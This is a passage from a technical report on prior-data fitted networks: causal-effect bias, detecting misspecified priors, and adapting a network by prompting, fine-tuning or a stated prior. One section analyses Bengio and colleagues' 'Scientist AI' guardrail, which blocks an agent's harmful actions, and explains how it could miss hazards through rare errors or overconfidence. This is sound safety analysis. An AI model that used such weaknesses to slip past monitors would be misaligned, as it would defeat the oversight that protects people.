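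Other studies also suggest that realism, at least as these statistics measure it, matters less than the variety of tasks. *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared networks trained on different priors and concluded that matching the statistics of real tables may help but isn't necessary. Two of its priors used real tables, one with the usual label column and the other with a randomly chosen column as the label. They had similar statistics but produced networks with different strengths, probably because random label columns create more varied tasks.

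Some evidence does favour more realistic synthetic tables. *What You Pretrain On Matters* calls standard synthetic priors "too well-behaved" because they leave out features of real data such as confounding and patterns in which values are missing. Its generator adds these features and creates mismatches between the labelled rows and the rows to predict. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) reports that this generator yields better networks and more realistic dependence between columns. The additions change the tasks as well as the columns, so the improvement doesn't show that realistic columns help by themselves.

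### Bias in estimates of causal effects

A prior that works well for prediction can still give wrong answers to causal questions. Suppose a treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Half the patients are severely ill and have a 30% chance of recovery without treatment, while the others are mildly ill and have a 70% chance. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Then 48% of treated patients recover, compared with 62% of untreated patients, so the treatment appears to lower the recovery rate by 14 points. The 24-point gap between this difference and the true effect is due to confounding, because severity affects both treatment and recovery.

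Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, generated 512 datasets from each of the priors behind TabPFN and two networks made for causal questions, CausalPFN and CausalFM. For TabPFN, they had to add a treatment column in the style of its generator. In all three priors, the gap between the true effect and the simple difference was concentrated around zero. A random program rarely makes treatment and outcome depend strongly on the same columns, so a network trained on its output starts with a prior that favors little confounding. In the example, this prior would pull the network's estimate from +10 towards −14.

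More data may not shrink this bias fast enough to keep the uncertainty interval reliable. For a coin's probability of heads, estimated from n flips, the prior's effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the interval narrows only as 1/√n, so the prior soon becomes negligible. With flexible priors over whole functions, the bias in a causal estimate can shrink more slowly than the interval. If it shrank as n^(−1/4), for instance, going from 100 to 10,000 patients would make the interval ten times narrower but the bias only about three times smaller. The estimate would approach the truth, but the interval could exclude the truth more and more often.

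Melnychuk and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require retraining. It uses a model of the probability of treatment to remove the error left by the model of the outcome. For each patient, the method subtracts the predicted outcome from the actual one, then divides the difference by the patient's probability of treatment if they were treated, or of no treatment if they weren't. It sums the results within each group, subtracts the untreated sum from the treated sum, divides by the total number of patients, and adds the result to the original estimate.

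Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts 48% for every treated patient and 62% for every untreated one. The treated patients contribute +12 points and the untreated −12, so the correction is +24 and the estimate moves from −14 to exactly +10. The division gives the few mild cases among the treated enough weight to represent all the mild cases in the population. When neither model is perfect, the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the estimate can be accurate even if each model improves fairly slowly.

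Getting an uncertainty interval as well requires applying the correction to many plausible versions of both the outcome model and the treatment model. TabPFN gives a separate predictive distribution for each patient, without showing how errors for different patients are correlated. Melnychuk and colleagues therefore start from TabPFN's predictions and generate the continuations with a simpler statistical model, because TabPFN is slow at this and often fails the martingale test. Each continuation yields one plausible version of either model.

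On synthetic data with strong confounding, the correction usually brought the uncertainty closer to that of a standard estimator with known large-sample guarantees. TabPFN was also run with and without the correction, using two settings for each, on 77 partly synthetic datasets from a 2016 competition. A corrected version came closest to the standard estimator in 71% of runs, and a corrected version had the best-calibrated intervals on 57% of the datasets. The correction changed CausalPFN little, perhaps because its training already includes outcomes both with and without treatment.

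The correction works less well on large datasets. On the synthetic data, the combined error of the two models stopped shrinking quickly enough once there were more than about 5,000 training rows, because TabPFN estimated treatment probabilities near 0 and 1 poorly. The correction depends most on accurate estimates at these extremes, because dividing by a probability close to zero magnifies any error in it. Melnychuk and colleagues conclude that, for causal estimates, current networks are mainly useful on medium-sized datasets.

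## Detecting data that the training prior does not cover

A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether its training prior fits the data. It reflects uncertainty about which task in the prior produced the data, given that one of them did. This is why the two-bias predictor assigned almost all its probability to a bias of 0.6 on flips of the 0.9 coin.

A trained network can be even more misleading. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate ten unknown means, each with a standard Gaussian prior, from one noisy measurement of each. The exact posterior for every mean has a standard deviation of 0.71, however extreme the measurements are. When all ten measurements were close to 2, the network's standard deviation was nearly zero. About 3% of the model's own simulations lie at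 least that far from the centre, so such data are not very unusual.

One way to check for data that the training prior does not cover is to compare the real data with the training data. Another is to compare the network's predictions with those of a slower method. The checks from earlier sections can miss such data, because the martingale test only shows whether predictions fit some prior, which may be the wrong one, and disagreement between networks does not reveal errors they share.

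### The probability of the observed data

A network that predicts a sequence step by step also assigns a probability to the whole sequence. A prior predictive check compares the network's log loss on the real data with its log losses on many sequences simulated from the training prior. If the real value is unusual among the simulated ones, the prior probably doesn't describe the data.

The check has to flag losses that are too low as well as too high. On 100 flips with 90 heads, the two-bias predictor's total log loss is 80.5 bits. On its own training data, the loss is usually about 98 bits, give or take 3. The predictor therefore assigns these flips a far higher probability than typical training data, even though it loses 34 bits more on them than it would if it knew the bias. A user who looked only for high losses would see nothing wrong. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) use the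 term "typical set" for the datasets whose log loss is close to its average under the model, in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* A network's posterior may be biased on datasets outside this set.

However, a single number such as the log loss can't reveal every mismatch. Suppose a predictor with a uniform prior over ordinary coins sees 100 flips of the sticky coin, 40 of them heads. Any given ordinary coin is equally likely to produce each sequence with 40 heads, so the predictor's log loss is the same for all of them and doesn't show that the coin is sticky. Counting the changes between heads and tails would expose the problem, because the sticky coin produces about 10 changes, while an ordinary coin that lands heads 40 times produces about 48.

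Running more checks catches more mismatches but also raises more false alarms. *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2024) combines 303 tests in one example, 300 of them aimed at distortions in particular parts of the data. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 15 would fail on average even on data that match the model. The method therefore computes one overall p-value that accounts for the number of tests.

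The check also covers only what the network predicts. A prior-data fitted network usually gives probabilities for labels but not for features, so its log loss may not reveal that the features are unlike any in training.

### Distance between real and simulated data

Most research on detection comes from simulation-based inference, in which a network learns from a scientific simulator. For example, an epidemiologist might write a program that simulates an outbreak for a given infection rate, then ask which rates could have produced the real case counts. The researcher draws parameters, which play the role of the task in meta-training, from a prior, runs the simulator and trains a network to output the posterior over the parameters for any dataset. Nobody knows the true parameters behind most real data, so users can't measure the network's error directly.

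When the simulator is wrong, a slower method such as a long MCMC run still approximates the posterior of the assumed model. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which presents a software library for this kind of inference, a network's output can deviate from that posterior and instead reflect the network's training data and architecture.

Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, developed an early test for this problem. Their system first uses a summary network to compress each dataset into a few numbers, from which a second network computes the posterior. They added a term to the training loss that makes the summaries of simulated datasets follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They then measured how far the summaries of real datasets lie from the simulated ones, using the maximum mean discrepancy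 (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(r, r′)] − 2E[k(s, r)].

Here s and s′ are summaries of simulated datasets, r and r′ are summaries of real ones, and k is a similarity measure that is high for nearby points and low for distant ones. If the two groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers computed the same quantity for fresh simulations and chose the value that 5% of them exceeded.

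In one experiment, they used reaction times to infer how people choose between two options, and contaminated 10% of the observations. They compared the network's posteriors with those from MCMC on 100 datasets of each kind.

| Contamination | Network's distance from MCMC | Distance in summary space |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
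| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The two distances rank the four cases in the same order, so the summary distance was a useful stand-in for an error that users normally can't see.

The test is less reliable with little data. Schmitt and colleagues applied it to a model of the first months of COVID-19 in Germany, using data generated from three altered simulators. With a single time series, the test detected 99.8% of cases from the simulator without public-health interventions, 78.9% from the one without the reporting process and 63.1% from the one without a stage of infection. With five series, it detected nearly all cases. The test did not flag the real German data, and the researchers concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because the German data contained only one series, and the test misses more than a third of single series from the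 simulator without the infection stage.

### Visible mismatches and harmful ones

An alarm doesn't always mean the posterior is wrong. In a simpler experiment, Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to estimate the two coordinates of a Gaussian distribution's centre from 100 points. The exact posterior depends on the points only through their average, so two summary numbers are enough. With two numbers, the test detected wrong priors but missed a change in the spread of the points and contamination by another distribution. These changes hardly affected the network's accuracy, measured against the exact posterior of the assumed model. With four, the test detected every change, but the network's errors also grew, probably because the extra numbers carried irrelevant features of the data into the second network, which had not been trained on such values.

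The missed changes were harmless only in the sense that the network stayed close to the exact posterior, which can itself be overconfident, as it was for the sticky coin. If the points have four times the assumed variance, the exact posterior's 95% interval for each coordinate contains the true value only about 67% of the time. A plot of the points would show the extra spread, but a two-number summary discards it.

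The opposite also happens, as with the real tables that looked unlike TabICL's training data without any measurable loss of relative accuracy. A user can therefore check the data to decide where to look, but needs another method to find out whether the posterior has changed.

### Comparison with a slower reference

The most direct way to measure a network's error is to recompute the posterior with a slower method. Doing this for every dataset would cancel the network's speed advantage, so *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) reserves it for suspicious cases.

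They first measure how far each real dataset's summary lies from the average simulated one, allowing for the spread and correlation of the summary numbers. Any dataset farther out than 95% of the simulations goes to a second step. There they take parameter values θ sampled from the network's posterior q(θ | x) and give each one the weight

p(x | θ) p(θ) / q(θ | x).

If the network's posterior is exact, all the importance weights are equal. If the weights differ moderately, reweighting the samples corrects the posterior. If a few huge weights dominate, the posterior is too inaccurate for reweighting to correct, and MCMC is used for that dataset instead.

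| Problem | Datasets | Flagged by distance | Repaired by reweighting | Sent to MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 481 | 425 | 56 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 1,502 | 827 | 675 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 1,313 | 1,215 | 98 |
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 477 | 357 | 120 |

The regression datasets came from the training prior, so the 4.8% that were flagged reflect the false-alarm rate the researchers had chosen. The extreme-value datasets came from a prior twice as wide as the one used in training, and almost half of them were flagged. In all four problems, reweighting corrected the results for more than half of the flagged datasets, so the network's posterior for those datasets still overlapped reasonably well with the exact one. The whole procedure was 5 to 120 times faster than running MCMC on every dataset.

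Its main weakness is that datasets that pass the first step get no further check, although Li and colleagues point out that a small distance doesn't guarantee a good posterior. They compared the network's posteriors for up to 100 accepted datasets per problem with long MCMC runs, and found that most were good, though less accurate than the reweighted ones. For important decisions, they suggest sending every dataset to the second step. That step requires a likelihood p(x | θ) that can be calculated, which many simulators don't provide. Since the weights and MCMC both use the assumed model, neither can show that the model is wrong.

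### Training on real data without known parameters

The reweighting formula can also improve the network during training. By Bayes' rule, p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x) equals p(x), the probability of the data, for every value of θ. Suppose a coin's bias is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability and the first flip is heads. The likelihood times the prior is 0.2 for the first bias and 0.3 for the second. The exact posterior probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so both ratios are 0.5. If a network instead gives posterior probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the ratios are 1 and 0.375. They can't both be the probability of heads, so the network must be wrong, and we can tell without knowing the coin's bias.

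Mishra and colleagues turned this into a self-consistency loss, the variance of the log of the ratio across parameter values. They computed this loss on real data whose true parameters were unknown and added it to the usual loss on simulated data. They proved that, if the likelihood is known, the exact posterior still minimises the combined loss, wherever the extra data come from.

In the problem with ten means, the network trained this way gave nearly exact posteriors even for data far outside both the simulations and the extra datasets. Adding four extra datasets to 1,024 simulations was enough for a clear improvement. With 100 means, accuracy improved but was no longer close to perfect. The researchers also analysed air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, computing the extra loss on data from eight of them. The ordinary network was badly wrong for many countries, while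 the network trained with the extra loss agreed closely with MCMC for all but one. Self-consistency training also reduced the prediction error on almost all of 1,000 simulated recordings of a neuron with unusual parameters.

The method works less well when a network also has to learn the likelihood. The two networks could then satisfy the self-consistency loss with estimates that are consistent with each other but wrong, for example by treating the data as uninformative and returning the prior as the posterior. The ordinary loss on simulations discourages this, but the errors in these experiments were larger than with a known likelihood. The method can also miss errors because it draws the parameter values from the network's own posterior. If the exact posterior has two separate peaks and the network reproduces only one, the ratio can be constant over all the values drawn.

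Self-consistency training still targets the exact posterior of the assumed model, so it can't correct a wrong model. Other methods change the target so that unusual features of the data have less influence. Elsemüller and colleagues tested one such approach, which trains the summary network to represent real and simulated datasets similarly. Their networks reconstructed handwritten digits from blurred images. When the researchers corrupted some pixels with black and white noise, the best of the aligned networks reduced the error from 0.326 to 0.207. But when the test digits came from another collection with narrower margins, a mismatch in the prior, alignment raised the error from 0.252 to between 0.312 and 0.393, because the summary network had learned to discard features that could have corrected the wrong prior.

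After alignment, failures can no longer be detected from the distance between real and simulated summaries. In the experiment with the other digits, this distance fell from 0.249 to 0.067 or less while the reconstructions got worse. In a simpler problem, an aligned network that failed badly on real data still performed well on simulations, so testing it on simulations would not have revealed the failure. A posterior predictive check, which runs the simulator with the inferred parameters and compares its output with the real data, detected the failures on the other digits. In the simpler problem, it detected failures caused by a wrong prior but not those caused by a wrong likelihood.

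*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that many of the more robust methods also must be refitted for each dataset. For example, *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly and Frazier, 2026) concentrates training on simulations that resemble the observed data. This improved accuracy and calibration on two synthetic problems and one real one, but a network trained for one dataset can't be reused freely on others.

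### Harm without a trace

Some harmful mismatches cannot be detected from the data. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, but a faulty recorder writes down a third of the heads, chosen at random, as tails. The recorded flips are then 60% heads and have the same distribution as flips of an ordinary 0.6 coin. After 1,000 flips, a network trained on accurately recorded coins will estimate that the bias is close to 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.015. The log loss is normal, the summaries look like those of simulated data, and MCMC gives the same answer. The network also predicts future records correctly, although its estimate of the coin's bias is wrong.

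Predictions can fail in the same way if the future differs from the past. If a coin's bias changes after flip 100, the first 100 flips contain no sign of the change.

The only remedy is information from elsewhere, such as a test of the recorder on a coin with a known bias. *MA-SBI* (2026) applies this idea to simulation-based inference by correcting the network's posterior with side information, such as text. On a benchmark designed to hide the calibration, its results were statistically equivalent to those of a reference network given the missing information. The correction helps only if someone has the relevant information and knows to supply it.

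### A safety proposal that depends on coverage

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a use of learned Bayesian prediction in which undetected errors could cause serious harm. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine would be a network that approximates exact Bayesian prediction from these theories. One intended use is as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

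Averaging over theories makes such a guardrail more cautious. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and an action has a 50% chance of causing harm under a theory with a posterior probability of 5%, but no chance under all other theories. The average probability of harm is 2.5%, so the guardrail blocks the action. It would allow the action if it used only the most probable theory.

The proposal assumes that training brings the network close to the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training objective has a single best solution and that more computing power makes the network more likely to get close to it. They expect to need relatively little real data, because the world model can generate unlimited synthetic data for training the inference machine. They acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories in narrow domains. Training on synthetic data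 makes the inference machine a meta-trained network like the others in this report, so it has the same risk of large errors on data that the world model rarely generates.

For coverage, the proposal relies on a prior like the universal one, which halves a theory's probability with each additional bit. Every theory that the chosen language can express therefore has some weight, although Bengio and colleagues leave open which language to use. That weight may still be too small to block a dangerous action. Suppose a theory that includes a certain hazard needs 20 more bits than one that leaves it out, and both explain all past observations equally well. The odds against the hazard are then about a million to one, so an exact Bayesian guardrail would allow the action.

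A formal follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), states the assumptions more precisely. It argues that, with enough computation, the network's predictions converge to the exact posterior, and it becomes vanishingly rare for the network to be highly confident when the posterior is not. For finite computation, the paper relies on safety margins and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large. It acknowledges that a single pass through a neural network can be unreliable on unfamiliar data, and adds a slower mode that averages over explicitly stated explanations.

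These replies only partly answer the doubts about convergence. Rare errors can still matter if an agent's unusual plans lead to the queries that cause them, and Li and Teng's results show that errors on rare tasks can be large. The paper excludes deliberately adversarial queries. Withholding uncertain answers helps only if the network's output shows its uncertainty, and the network that collapsed to zero variance would have shown none. Wide margins and the slower mode might catch some of these cases, but the paper doesn't test them.

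Bengio and colleagues state that the exact posterior can be wrong because of a poor prior, a misspecified model or too little data. Their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. Their main safety result addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor whose errors combine across many queries to hide a harmful plan. It does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Comparing the network with a slower reference could reveal some of its approximation errors, but for a hazard that has never occurred there may be no data to check the prior against.

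## Adapting a trained network to a different prior

When a network has the wrong prior, its users can put a prompt before the data, train the weights further, or switch to a network that accepts a prior as an input. Developers can also guard against a mismatch by training on a wider range of tasks than they expect the network to face.

| Method | What it requires | Can it add tasks that the training prior excludes? |
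|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A suitable prompt, or sample data for learning one | Not with an ordinary prompt |
| Further training | Data from the new tasks and access to the weights | Yes |
| Prior as an input | Related datasets or a stated prior, and usually a network trained on many priors | Reliably only within the range of those priors |
| Wider training prior | A broader data generator before training starts | Yes, if the developers include them |

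### What a prompt can select

An exact Bayesian predictor treats a prompt as evidence, so its posterior after the prompt serves as its prior for the data that follow. Genewein and colleagues used this to work out which new priors a prompt can produce. They then tried to steer their LSTM and transformer, both trained on coins with uniformly random biases, to two targets. One was a single coin with a 0.2 probability of heads, and the other was an equal mixture of coins with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

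An ordinary prompt can adapt the predictor to the single coin. One head and five tails turn the uniform prior into Beta(2, 6), which favours biases near 0.2. Suppose 50 more flips follow, 10 of them heads. The exact predictor's regret on those flips, compared with a predictor that knows the bias, is 2.8 bits without the prompt and 1.5 bits with it. No other six-flip prompt gives a lower regret. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails cuts the regret to 0.3 bits. In general, a well-chosen prompt of L flips leaves a regret of about ½ log₂(1 + n/L) over the next n flips, which is below half a bit only when L exceeds n.

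No prompt can turn the uniform prior into the mixture of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, because the mixture has two separate peaks and any prompt produces a Beta distribution with a single peak, which narrows as the prompt gets longer. A prompt of mostly tails improves predictions for the 0.2 coin but worsens them for the 0.8 coin. The best compromise with six flips is three heads and three tails, but this shifts probability towards fair coins, which never occur in the mixture. On 50 typical flips from either coin, it raises the regret from 2.8 bits without a prompt to 3.4. The exact predictor for the mixture has a regret of 1 bit, because it only has to learn which of the two coins it has.

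A prompt also can't introduce a new kind of task, because Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by its likelihood, so a task that starts with zero probability stays at zero. No sequence of flips will make a Bayesian predictor whose prior includes only ordinary coins treat a coin as sticky. The training prior of a large language model is unknown, so it is often hard to tell whether a task is new in this sense.

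These limits depend on the training prior. If it has two peaks, for example at biases of 0.4 and 0.6, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails preserves both. If the prior includes sources that draw a new coin for each stretch of flips, a prompt of many stretches can show which coins are common. Genewein and colleagues prove that an exact predictor using the universal prior can approximate any computable distribution after such a prompt, although the prompt may have to be very long.

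### Learned prefixes and changed weights

The networks in these experiments convert each flip into one of two vectors of 128 numbers, one for heads and one for tails. Soft prompting places six vectors before the sequence and adjusts them by gradient descent to improve the predictions that follow. These vectors can take any values, and the network's weights stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues compared soft prompting with the best of all 64 ordinary six-flip prompts, with two more restricted kinds of learned prefix, and with several ways of changing the weights. They tuned on sequences of 50 flips and measured regret on 2,048 sequences of 200 flips.

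On the single coin, soft prompting was the only kind of prefix that matched the optimal predictor, which has zero regret because it knows the bias. It did so for both networks, and performance worsened only slightly between flips 50 and 200. On the mixture, soft prompting reduced the regret but never reached the optimum, even with 25 vectors instead of six. Retraining all the weights reached the optimum for both networks. LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the weight matrices, reached it on the transformer, and two methods that retrain only the input or output layers reached it on the LSTM.

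The Bayesian argument explains why ordinary prompts fail, but it doesn't strictly apply to soft prompts, which put the network into internal states that no sequence of flips would produce. Soft prompting even brought a transformer with random weights close to Laplace's rule, although its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond flip 50. Because that network had no learned prior to update, a successful soft prefix is weak evidence that the target was in the training prior. The failure of soft prompting on the mixture is an experimental finding that might not hold for larger networks.

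The experiments also provide little evidence about adapting a network when data from the target is scarce. Learning the prefixes and changing the weights each used 256,000 sequences from the target, as many as the original training used.

### Further training with replay

Changing the weights can add new tasks, but it can also spoil predictions on old ones. A common safeguard is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new. Suppose a share λ of the sequences comes from the new tasks and the rest from the old ones. If ξ_new and ξ_old are the exact predictors for the two groups, the best predictor for the combined data is

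ξ_mix(x) = λ ξ_new(x) + (1 − λ) ξ_old(x).

Li and Teng derive a guarantee for each group from their distribution-shift theorem, by setting C to 1/λ for the new tasks. The argument is the same as for a single rare task, with λ in place of the task's weight. Because ξ_mix(x) is at least λ ξ_new(x), the exact predictor for the combined data loses at most log₂(1/λ) bits more than ξ_new on any sequence, which is the price of not knowing that the task is new. If the network's KL gap on the combined data is η, its total squared distance from ξ_mix on the new tasks is at most (ln 2)η/λ. Compared with ξ_new, the network's average excess squared error on the new tasks is therefore at most

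(ln 2)(√log₂(1/λ) + √(η/λ))².

This bound is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. The same argument applies to the old tasks, with 1 − λ in place of λ. The table gives both bounds for a gap of 0.01 bits.

| Share of new tasks (λ) | Bound for new tasks | Bound for old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 8.9 |

The bound no longer depends on how rare the new tasks were in the original training. A task that made up a millionth of the training prior had a bound of 7,560 at the same gap. Giving it a tenth of the training lowers the bound to 3.2 and harms the other tasks very little. Without replay, λ is 1 and there is no bound for the old tasks.

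The guarantee applies only if the network reaches a small gap on the combined data, which a short training run on a few examples may not achieve. It also covers only the new tasks the trainers supplied. If those tasks are a poor sample of the tasks in use, part of the original mismatch remains.

### Further training on real tables

In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested further training on a deployed network, TabPFNv2, which had already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. They trained it for another 20,000 steps on 71 real tables from Kaggle and OpenML, a public repository of datasets. At each step, the network received up to 20,000 rows of one table and predicted the labels of 40% of them from the rest.

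They used a very low learning rate and a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current and original weights, rather than replay. This discourages large weight changes but doesn't directly measure or limit the loss on the old tasks, so the bounds above don't apply.

The test used 29 other real datasets. For each one, the researchers computed the ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and rescaled it so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. The average score rose by 0.022, from 0.954 to 0.976. The OpenML tables alone raised it by 0.019 and the Kaggle tables alone by 0.015, so their benefits overlapped heavily.

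Training on more tables did not necessarily improve the score. About 97,000 web tables from CommonCrawl lowered it, while 658 tables from GitTables raised it, though by less than the 71 chosen by hand. Garg and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the CommonCrawl tables, which had about 100 rows and 7 columns on average, compared with about 1,000 rows in GitTables and at least 10,000 in the chosen set.

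Some of the improvement may come from training on longer inputs, which reduces the network's own error, rather than from a more realistic prior. The original training used tables of up to 2,048 rows, and the gain from further training increased with the number of rows shown at each step. Continuing the training on equally large synthetic tables would help to separate the two effects. *TabPFN-Wide* (2025) continued TabPFN's training on synthetic tables for a different purpose, to handle far more columns than its original training included.

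Real tables are also scarce. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) notes that training on them limits the number of distinct tables and that developers must keep them separate from the test benchmarks. To keep them separate, Garg and colleagues compared names, column labels and hashes of rows and columns, and trained only on tables with more than 10,000 rows, because every test dataset had fewer. They trained for 20,000 steps on 71 tables, so the network saw each table about 280 times. With so few tasks, more training could favour memorising them, as it did in the regression experiments with short lists.

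### Inferring the prior from related datasets

A network can also receive information about the prior along with the data. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* uses a prompt made of whole datasets, each from a different task but all from the same prior. Suppose the prompt contains flips of 20 earlier coins, and each coin landed heads about 20% or about 80% of the time. A predictor that has learned to infer priors can infer that the next coin is probably one of these two kinds. After that coin lands heads once, it can predict heads on the next flip with probability about 0.68. A predictor with a uniform prior could never learn this mixture from flips of one coin.

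In the main experiments, each task was a regression with eight weights, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The researchers drew a new μ between −8 and 8 for each training sequence. They then gave the transformer 20 datasets of 50 points from that prior, followed by a dataset from the task it had to predict.

The prior matters most when the target dataset is small. With noise of variance 0.25, a single weight and n examples at x = 1, the exact estimate of the weight is

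(4n × average output + μ) / (4n + 1).

A predictor that assumes μ = 0 when μ is really 8 will be off by 1.6 after one example but only 0.1 after 20.

The researchers compared the transformer with hierarchical MCMC, which received the same datasets and the correct form of the model but also had to infer μ. When μ was within the trained range, the two gave nearly identical predictions. When μ was outside it and target data were scarce, the transformer did better. The hierarchical method's prior ruled out values of μ above 8, so it could not infer them, while the transformer seems to have extrapolated. This is another case where a network predicts better by departing from the exact predictor for its training distribution.

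A network could also misuse the earlier datasets by treating them as more data from the target task. To test this, the researchers kept the target data fixed and changed the earlier datasets. They then compared the transformer's predictions with those of two Bayesian methods, one that pooled all the data and one that knew the true prior. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the method that knew the true prior.

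Extrapolation had limits when the shape of the prior changed. With Student's t-distributions as priors, a network trained only on the lightest tails still worked on moderately heavy ones, but failed once the tails were so heavy that the prior had no finite variance or mean. Hierarchical MCMC that assumed the same limited range of priors failed in almost the same places, so most of the failure came from that assumption and not from the network. Including very heavy tails in training gave nearly exact predictions across the whole range of tail weights.

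Other failures came from the network. One version was trained on inputs containing up to 10 earlier datasets. With 10, its KL divergence from the exact predictions was 0.0014, slightly lower than hierarchical MCMC's 0.0025. With 20, its divergence rose to 0.032, while hierarchical MCMC's fell to 0.0022. The extra evidence about the prior made the network's predictions worse, probably because the input was longer than any in training. A user of such a network would do better to discard datasets beyond the training maximum.

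An experiment with real temperature records shows a more serious risk. The network predicted temperatures in a region from earlier readings there, with or without two extra datasets from the same region at other times. When the training data covered all of 2019, the extra datasets improved the test log loss from −2.02 to −2.33, and they still helped in 2020. (Log loss can be negative for continuous outcomes because a probability density can exceed 1.) When the researchers trained on the first half of 2019 and tested on the second, the extra datasets raised the log loss from −0.39 to 7.13, even though they had improved it from −1.28 to −2.06 on validation data from the last two weeks of the first half. The extra datasets also worsened the predictions of a version of the network that ignored their order, but by much less.

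With this method, a mismatch can therefore still arise, but in the distribution over priors instead of in a single prior. The network can adapt to a new prior if it resembles the priors used in training, but training still fixes the range of priors and how they relate to the extra datasets.

### Stating the prior directly

If users know the new prior, they may be able to state it instead of supplying examples. *Distribution Transformers* (2025) describes networks that take a prior and observed data as input and output a posterior, without retraining when the prior changes. They represent both the prior and the posterior as mixtures of Gaussians, so the prior can have several peaks.

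The network in *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024) takes the prior for each unknown quantity as a histogram. It was trained on random priors, 80% of them smooth mixtures of Gaussians and the rest flat. On a Gaussian model with an unknown mean and standard deviation, where the exact posterior could be computed on a grid, the network approximated the posterior under the stated prior well. But separate histograms can't express a belief that two quantities tend to be high together. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) describes a more flexible transformer that accepts either histograms or related datasets.

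A network that never trained on multiple priors can sometimes be adapted too, because Bayes' rule implies that

new posterior ∝ old posterior × (new prior / old prior).

The formula gives the exact new posterior if the old posterior is exact and the old prior is nonzero wherever the new one is. Where the old prior is much smaller than the new one, the ratio is large and magnifies any error in the network's posterior, similar to the effect of rare tasks. Where the old prior is zero, the formula can't be used. *PriorGuide* (2025) changes the prior at run time in a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns noise into posterior samples. It needs no training on a set of priors and can handle correlated quantities. Its predictions were more accurate than the unadapted network's in every scenario tested, and its advantage over other methods was clearest when the new prior was strong.

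Sometimes the prior changes steadily, as when a robot's joints wear out. Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli (2021), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity*, trained an agent on tasks from many simulated Gaussian priors, with the mean and variance of each prior as part of the input. After training, the agent estimates the current task's parameters at the end of each episode. A Gaussian process fitted to the past estimates then predicts the next task's parameters, and this prediction serves as the new prior. The pattern of change doesn't have to be known during training, but a sudden break from it would make the predicted prior misleading.

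All these methods depend on the stated prior being right. A network that accurately follows a wrong prior will make the same errors as exact Bayesian inference with that prior.

### The price of a wider prior

When developers don't know the new prior in advance, they can train the network on a wider range of tasks than they expect. If only the expected tasks occur, the network will be less accurate than one trained on those alone, because it also has to rule out tasks that never occur.

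Adding extra tasks can increase loss on the original tasks only slightly if the extra tasks make up only part of the training. For example, suppose the prior allows only biases of 0.4 and 0.6, and a tenth of the training coins are replaced with coins whose biases are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. On 0.4 and 0.6 coins, the exact predictor's extra loss is then at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits per coin, however long the sequence. On the 0.9 coin, its regret after 1,000 typical flips falls from 327.5 bits to at most 8.7, which is the uniform predictor's 5.4 plus log₂(10), or 3.3. Training only on uniform coins would remove most of those 3.3 bits, but would raise the extra loss on a 0.6 coin to 3.7 bits over 1,000 flips.

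Widening the whole prior adds more log loss when tasks have many parameters. Suppose the true regression weights have a standard deviation of 1 but the training weights have a standard deviation of 4. The extra log loss from the wrong prior is at most 1.3 bits per weight, or about 11 bits for a task with eight weights and 660 bits for one with 500. As with coins, a prior that is too narrow does far more harm. Training with a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is 4 adds up to 8.8 bits per weight. But with 500 weights and few data, the extra loss from the wide prior would still be substantial.

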